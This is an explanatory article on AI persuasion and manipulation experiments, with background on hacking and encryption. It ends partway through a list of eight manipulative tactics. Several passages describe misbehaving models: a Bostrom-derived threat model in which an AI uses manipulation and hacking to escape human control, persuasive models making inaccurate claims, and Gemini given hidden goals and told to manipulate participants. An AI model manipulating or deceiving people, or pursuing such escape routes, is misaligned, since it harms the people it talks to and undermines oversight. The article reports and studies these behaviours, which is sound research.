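# Can AI manipulate people and break encryption? The evidence on persuasion, hacking and code-breaking by current models

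## The two fears and what would count as evidence for them

Large language models are computer programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Such models can hold a conversation, do advanced mathematics and, increasingly, write working software. These skills have raised two fears. One is that a model could talk almost anyone into almost any belief or act. The other is that a model could break into any computer system and read any encrypted message.

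Both fears are older than the current models. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists "social manipulation" and "hacking" among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. Manipulation would bring it supporters and help it escape human control, and hacking would bring it money, hardware and infrastructure.

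### Persuasion

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the fear of persuasion. In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

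Altman's 2023 claim compares AI with people, which makes it weaker than it sounds. People are often bad at changing each other's minds, so a system could outdo the best human campaigner and still not persuade most of its listeners.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated the stronger version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He imagined models much more powerful than today's, embedded in people's daily lives and able to influence them over months or years. He thought it likely that such models could end up "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" into any ideology, and that an unscrupulous ruler could use them to keep a population loyal. His evidence is "AI psychosis" (delusions that build up in long conversations with a model) and "AI girlfriends", which suggest to him that models already have a powerful psychological influence. These cases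 are evidence about some users, and he extrapolates from them to most people and any ideology.

For the worst case to come true, a message has to reach people, hold their attention and change their beliefs. The change then has to outlast the conversation and affect what they do, such as how they vote or where they send money. Some people drop out at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches half of a population, half of those people pay attention, one in ten of the attentive changes their mind, half of those changes last, and one in five of the people still convinced acts on the new belief. The share who act is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.25% of the population. That is far from brainwashing most people, but 2,500 people in every million is plenty for a fraudster and could decide a close election.

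An experiment that pays volunteers to talk to a model guarantees the model reach and attention, so it measures only the model's effect on people who are already listening. In Amodei's scenario, the model has both because it is a personal assistant that someone consults every day. It can also repeat a message over years, which a half-hour experiment cannot test.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. The University of Birmingham page quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, who mentions persuading people to eat better as a good use of influence. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons, so a lie that changes someone's mind is both persuasion and manipulation. Whether influence is manipulative depends on the method, not the result. A doctor who invents a shadow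 on a smoker's X-ray manipulates him, even if he quits and lives longer because of it. Giving him accurate figures on lung cancer could persuade him without manipulating him. Many cases fall in between, such as a carefully selected list of true facts, and a measured change of opinion isn't enough to tell which kind of influence produced it.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

The usual test is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which talks to the model or reads text from it, or a control group, which does something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them afterwards comes from the treatment or from luck. Statistical methods estimate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the model's effect from the effect of that week's news,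 or from people's tendency to answer the same question differently the second time.

The control group determines what a persuasion experiment can show. If the control group chats about an unrelated subject, the experiment can show whether the model persuades people at all. If the control group hears a human argue the same case, the experiment can show whether the model persuades better than that human. Any claim of "superhuman" persuasion needs this second comparison, with a human who is good at persuading.

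Researchers often report the result as a percentage-point effect, which is the difference between the treated and control groups, either in their average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share of people who act or answer a certain way. If the treated group rates its support for a policy at 54 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 4 points. That effect could come from everyone moving a little or from one person in 25 swinging from total opposition to total support. Percentage points are easy to confuse with relative change. If the share of people who donate rises from 10% to 12%, the effect is 2 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 20%.

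To support the strongest form of the fear, an experiment would have to show that firmly held beliefs shifted by many tens of points and that the shift was still present months later. Much smaller effects can still matter when a model talks to millions of people.

### Hacking

Amodei also voiced the strongest form of the hacking fear. He wrote that sufficiently powerful AI could likely "compromise any computer system in the world" and then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. In a footnote, he says that attack and defence may be fairly well matched in computer security, but that he worries about a world in which one country's AI is the most powerful and nobody else can keep up.

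Officials have made a more modest and more urgent claim. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most capable models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement that the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, lists under 22 June. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year and cited no classified sources for the conclusion. Wide access to good hacking tools would be a serious change, but it is far short of being able to break into any system.

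A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a missing check on who may open a file. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a useful exploit because modern systems have further defences, so an attack that might have taken control causes only a crash. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and for which no patch (a corrective update) exists. Attackers often do not need a zero-day, since many system owners leave known flaws unpatched for months.

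Finding a flaw and building an exploit are the first two steps of an attack, and they typically get an attacker onto one machine, which seldom holds anything valuable. The attacker still has to move through a defended network, collecting passwords and permissions, and then do harm before anyone notices and cuts off access. Defenders can stop the attack at any step. But an attacker can try thousands of organisations and needs only one of them to be careless, and a stolen password makes the first two steps unnecessary. A model could therefore be a real danger to badly run networks and still fail against well-run ones. The claim about "any computer system" depends on whether a model can break into well-run networks too.

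Ability is what a model can do, and uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they already had. A model that carries out an attack any hobbyist could run with free software has the ability but gives that hobbyist no uplift. Uplift can be large even when the model cannot finish an attack alone, for example if it saves an expert a month of searching. Measuring uplift requires a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model.

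### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The fear is that AI will find a mathematical way to read it without the key. Mario Gongora's *Digital security* asks what would follow if AI found shortcuts that defeat existing cryptography on conventional computers. In December 2026, a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken the widely used RSA scheme. Shortly afterwards, Matthew Prince, who heads Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, spoke of discoveries that AI companies had briefed him on but that he could not describe. Gongora reports that when someone asked what they affected, Prince replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, a real break of RSA would let attackers forge digital signatures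 and read protected traffic, exposing online banking and software updates, among other things.

There are two main kinds of encryption. In a shared-key cipher, both sides use the same secret key. The standard one is AES, which encrypts most of the data sent over the internet. It is fast, but two strangers first need a way to agree on a key without eavesdroppers learning it. Public-key schemes solve this problem by giving each user a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which stays secret. The Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet* explains that these schemes let a phone and a website agree on a secret key over an open network. They also provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An eavesdropper who broke the public-key step would get the AES key, even if AES itself were secure.

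Public-key schemes depend on problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA is the simplest to show. Multiplying the primes 5 and 11 gives 55. The public key is 55 and a second number, such as 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after division by 55, which is 9. The private key is 27. Raising 9 to the 27th power and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The owner needs the two primes to work out the private key. They compute (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, then find a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11, but in 2,048-bit RSA the product has 617 digits, and no publicly known method can split it in any useful time on existing computers.

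Elliptic-curve schemes use points on a curve instead of primes. Adding a point to itself a secret number of times is easy, but recovering that number from the result is hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve both this problem and factoring. No quantum computer of that size exists yet. Such machines pose a much smaller threat to AES.

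The replacements are post-quantum schemes, most prominently ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, which the US standards institute NIST approved in August 2024. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of, roughly, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. The lattices in these standards are "structured", meaning they consist of repeated pieces. The repetition keeps keys small and the arithmetic fast, but it may also give an attacker a pattern to exploit. The switch has already begun because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once that becomes possible, a strategy that Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls "harvest-now-decrypt-later".

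Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have attacked them for years and failed, so a machine that is good at mathematics matters because it might find attacks they missed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in July, thought the timing could hardly be better, since the world is changing its public-key schemes anyway and can test the new ones first. His exceptions were if AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether", or if we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where shared-key ciphers work and public-key encryption is impossible.

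### Bits, and two meanings of "broken"

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A scheme has n-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. For a good shared-key cipher, the best known attack takes nearly as many steps as trying every key. The times below are for an imaginary machine that tests a billion billion (10¹⁸) keys every second.

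| Security level | Keys to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | under a tenth of a second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 81 bits | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 28 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 129 bits | 6.8 × 10³⁸ | 22 trillion years |

A key's length differs from its security level. AES with a 128-bit key offers about 128 bits of security, but NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits, because known methods can factor a number far faster than trying every possible divisor.

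A theoretical break is an attack that needs less computation than the best known attack, or than the scheme was promised to require, but still too much to run. An attack that cut a 128-bit cipher to 126 bits would be four times faster than trying every key, but would still take almost three trillion years on the imaginary machine. A practical break is one that someone could run against a scheme at the key sizes in use. In *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, the cryptographer Chris Peikert tells Metz that an attack would be "very, very serious" if existing clusters or supercomputers could execute it. Mallory Knodel (2026) draws the same distinction in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writing that "a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break". Theoretical breaks still deserve attention because later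 work may improve them.

An attacker can also bypass encryption without breaking the mathematics. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, a programming mistake in a widely used encryption library, let outsiders read the memory of web servers, including private keys. Attackers don't need cryptanalysis (the study of how to defeat ciphers and signature schemes) if they have a stolen key. They can also take over a phone, which has to unscramble messages for its owner to read, or trick the owner into giving up a login code. When Amodei writes of AI reading the world's communications, he means this route, through compromised computers. The two fears overlap here, since a persuasive message may be the easiest way into a secure system.

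### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on these fears. A randomised experiment can show that a model caused a change in the participants under the experiment's conditions. A capability test shows what a model can do on artificial tasks, against whatever defences the designers included. A flaw that a model finds in real software is solid evidence once the maintainers confirm it, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out the rest of an attack. Reports of attacks show that something happened in the world, but they usually rely on the word of the victim or the model's developer, and they leave out anything nobody detected. Other experts can check published mathematics line by line, though Knodel points out that even a computer-verified proof does not necessarily have the security consequences people attribute to it. When nothing has been published to support a claim,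 outsiders can only judge the speaker's record, access and interests.

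## Randomised experiments on whether models change minds

### The standard design

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots measure opinion twice. A participant, usually a paid volunteer from an online panel, rates how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to chat with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that hears no argument, and they rate the statement again. Some researchers also ask again weeks or months later.

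Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, then the treated group ends at 60 and the control group at 51. The effect is 9 points rather than 10, because the control group moved a point without hearing any argument. If the groups are 3 points apart a month later, a third of the effect has lasted. The first rating also makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can compare people who started in about the same place. They usually report a 95% confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the result could easily be due to chance.

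*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, so most seem to have stayed by choice.

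The best-known models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which some participants read instead. This implies the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had found no clear advantage for conversation.

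A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The same experiments tested whether a model's persuasiveness depended on its size, its later training, its instructions or the information it had about the person it was talking to.

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's main training, and found that each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points of persuasion (interval 1.1 to 2.1). The relationship was clearest among models that the researchers had given the same final training. Among the commercial models, which each company finishes training by its own secret methods, the estimate was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9).

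Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

The researchers also trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. A small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial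 models gained only 0.6 points. A simpler method, training models to imitate the most successful conversations, had no detectable effect.

The Llama result matters for misuse because someone who wants a persuasive model does not need one of the largest systems. Safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic builds into its own product also don't protect against misuse of a model running on someone else's computer.

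Instructions made a similar difference. The researchers tried eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. That simple prompt outperformed two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument.

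Personalisation had little effect. In some conversations the model was given the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, and some of the training methods also used their age, gender, politics and other details. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average (interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more than 1 point.

An earlier experiment had pointed the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper, 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If 50 in 100 people would move towards a human opponent's position, this means about 65 in 100 would move towards GPT-4's, not 91.

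Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. This doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are close together. The 2025 experiments compared personalised with unpersonalised conversations directly and with far more people, so their small estimate of personalisation's effect deserves more weight. That estimate applies to one short conversation, with no earlier ones to draw on. An assistant someone has used for years would have far more information about them than a questionnaire provides, and these trials did not test one.

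#### Facts, true and false

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (interval 0.2 to 0.4). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. They randomly assigned prompts, not claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy conversations could explain part of the association.

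The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They had first confirmed on a sample that its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive version.

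A further test suggests that lying is not what makes the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across the experiments, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims more likely appear because a model instructed to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and continues making claims.

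To estimate how persuasive the best combination of methods could be, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest expected effect. These conversations shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate. A shift of 26.5 points is large by the standards of persuasion research, but the researchers measured it straight after the conversation.

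### Candidates and conspiracy theories

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of political candidates. These may be harder to move than opinions on a policy, which many people have never thought hard about. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*.

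*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, but more than two points according to the website Brewminate. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland, where the team recruited 1,530 and 2,118 people respectively before the 2025 elections.

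The smaller American effects fit the idea that opinions on familiar subjects are harder to change. By the autumn of 2024, few facts about Trump or Harris would have been new to most Americans. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Hackenburg's team found a similar proportion for policies.

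Facts again accounted for much of the persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy persuaded voters better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a chatbot without intending to.

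Conspiracy theories are a still harder case, because believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they held and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale.

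The effect was still present two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The researchers have since put a "correction archive" of the study's data online, so the exact figures may change.

Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy theories, called the study an important step forward but doubted that it had removed the needs that draw people to such theories. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* notes that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

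The 2024 result remains the best evidence that a short conversation with a model can shift a firmly held belief for months. The beliefs in question were false, and the model had plenty of good evidence against them. Later work by Costello and others found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so a claim need not be true for a model to persuade people of it. But the 2024 result doesn't imply that a model could change a well-founded belief for as long, when the person can check the argument against the evidence and see that it is weak.

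### Models against people

Of the results above, only those from the GPT-4 debates show whether a human could have done the same. In some earlier comparisons, text by models was at least as persuasive as text by people, and in others it was less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), a statistical summary of such comparisons, attributes much of this variation to differences in context.

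A common weakness of these experiments was that the human persuaders had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

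Of the 1,242 people in this experiment, 354 were persuaders and 888 took the quiz. Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The difference is 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was small when it argued for correct answers and larger when it argued for wrong ones.

The percentages overstate how often people changed their minds. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so when Claude argued for a correct answer, most people would have chosen it anyway. Accuracy was 82% with honest help from Claude and 78% with honest help from humans.

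The team then ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. So even within this one quiz, the results don't show that AI models in general persuade better than humans. The human persuaders were also ordinary online workers, who typed about 14 words per question while Claude wrote about 70.

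Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human opponents for the models. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and then chatted by text with a human or a model, typically for about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

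The human persuaders included the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group was made up of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue about, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations for various causes during their careers.

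The models beat all of them. The table gives effects in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | The models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
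| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. After the coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. No individual human, coached or not, had an estimated effect as high as the models' average.

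#### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The models wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write short messages and wait about as long as a human would take. With these limits, the lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

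The slowed-down models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of words did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Liu's team had suggested confident language as another explanation, because Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and these were associated with success in the quiz. But in the contest with the debaters, the models used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so confident language can't be the general explanation.

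The models won because they argued about as well as a very good debater and wrote far more, not because they had special insight into the people they were talking to. The chat system made this advantage larger than it might be elsewhere, because it stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign could let its staff do both, but it would also have no reason to slow down a chatbot, so the advantage is real.

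#### Donations

Participants give up nothing by changing an opinion, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 17,950 responses. The models got people to sign petitions and donate money. But success at changing opinions did not reliably predict success at changing actions, and conversations packed with information worked less well on actions than on opinions.

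The last of the 2026 experiments compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

The 1,528 people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the 341 people in the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0). The 1,019 who talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group (1.5 to 11.6). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the difference between Claude and the canvassers at 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), so Claude increased giving by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

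This is better evidence than an opinion rating because the money was real, but people had only just received it and did not yet think of it as theirs. Giving away 20 pence of a bonus is also a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment, and canvassers normally speak to donors face to face. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable remaining effect.

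### Are the models "superhuman"?

The 2026 contest supports calling the models superhuman at persuasion in text chats between strangers, if "superhuman" means better than skilled humans at the same task. The models led on all ten policies, and they led whether the humans relied mainly on facts or on stories, shared values and careful listening. Altman's 2023 prediction has largely come true in this setting. The contest did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or test persuasion by a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

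The same data are strong evidence against the idea that models can make people believe anything. The models moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Someone who moved only from 45 to 55 counts as a convert, and more than half of the opponents still did not support the policy.

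Most of the change also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

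A lasting shift of 2 points from one short chat is not trivial. A few points can look impressive because ordinary political messages do very little. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect of 3.9 points was about four times that of the advertisements researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which puts a typical advertisement at about 1 point. An effect of that size is useful to a campaign, but nearly all of the other side's voters still stay on that side.

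#### What the trials leave out

The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, at about £12 an hour in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Hardly anyone outside a study spends a quarter of an hour reading a stranger's case for a change in government policy, and people who would refuse to start such a chat may also be harder to persuade. Both of the big British studies list this as a major limit on what their results mean for public opinion. The experiments don't measure how much of the effect would remain in a real election.

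Self-reported attitudes may also reflect demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This was a clear risk in the election experiments, where, as Nature Asia points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Participants might also move a slider a few points out of courtesy after reading six minutes of polite argument.

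Demand effects are less of a threat to the comparison between models and humans. In the 2026 contest, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a model or a human, so courtesy should have raised the ratings for both. The researchers add that politeness can't easily explain a change still visible months later. That is a fair defence of the 2 points that lasted, but politeness could still account for part of the 11 points that vanished.

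The quiz and the donations avoid some of these problems, because a wrong answer or a gift cost participants money. Models did well in both, so their persuasive effect extends beyond how people fill in rating scales.

Almost all of these trials measured a single conversation or a handful of them, so the largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated conversations over time. Repetition might sustain or strengthen an effect, as Amodei fears. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

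The quiz results weakly suggest that repetition can also make a model less persuasive. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had seen it argue for something they were confident was false, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for the human persuaders. But the quiz takers already knew the answers to many of the questions, so they could quickly tell when the model was wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar policy usually can't do that.

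## Experiments on manipulation and harmful decisions

Researchers studying manipulation have to measure a model's methods and their consequences separately. A persuasion score doesn't measure whether a chatbot manipulated people or whether listening to it left them better or worse off.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. A false deadline counts even if the listener ignores it, because it is still an attempt to bypass their judgement. Efficacy is how well the influence works. Ideally it would show whether people end up worse off, but researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out. The Google DeepMind team instead recorded whether people changed their beliefs or actions, so its efficacy figures include the effect of honest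 arguments as well as manipulative tactics.

### Policies, investments and supplements

The DeepMind study consists of nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and used Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy experiments, participants gave their opinion of a proposal before and after hearing one side of the case. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and then decided whether to stake a further bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective but with a greater risk of side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the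 funds and the supplements, and told participants this only at the end.

About a third of the participants talked to Gemini after it had been given a hidden goal and told to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal but had been told not to deceive anyone or make up information. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments or reviews instead of talking to a model. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who began on the other side.

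| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

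Gemini had its largest effect in finance, where nearly two-thirds of the people who had preferred the other fund switched. The paper's odds ratio of 3.44 for switching funds can make the effect seem larger than it was, since fewer than twice as many people switched after talking to the manipulative Gemini as after reading the cards.

In health, Gemini without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, and it was significantly worse at strengthening people's existing preferences. The small differences in policy donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.

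The cards may explain part of the contrast between domains. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users and changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance, so Gemini had a harder baseline to beat. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and poorly informed about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safety rules for medical topics made it stay close to the information in its instructions. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand an unfamiliar choice.

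The finance result doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Gemini argued for the safe fund with some people and the risky fund with others, and each was a reasonable choice for some people. Someone who moves their savings out of a volatile fund after a one-sided conversation may be better off.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the United States and Britain showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit money or take other action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing beliefs. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they don't show that Gemini is better at manipulating people in one country than in another. Indian participants could be readier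 to sign petitions whether or not they talk to Gemini.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight tactics in Gemini's replies on public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or demonising a group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
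- false urgency or scarcity

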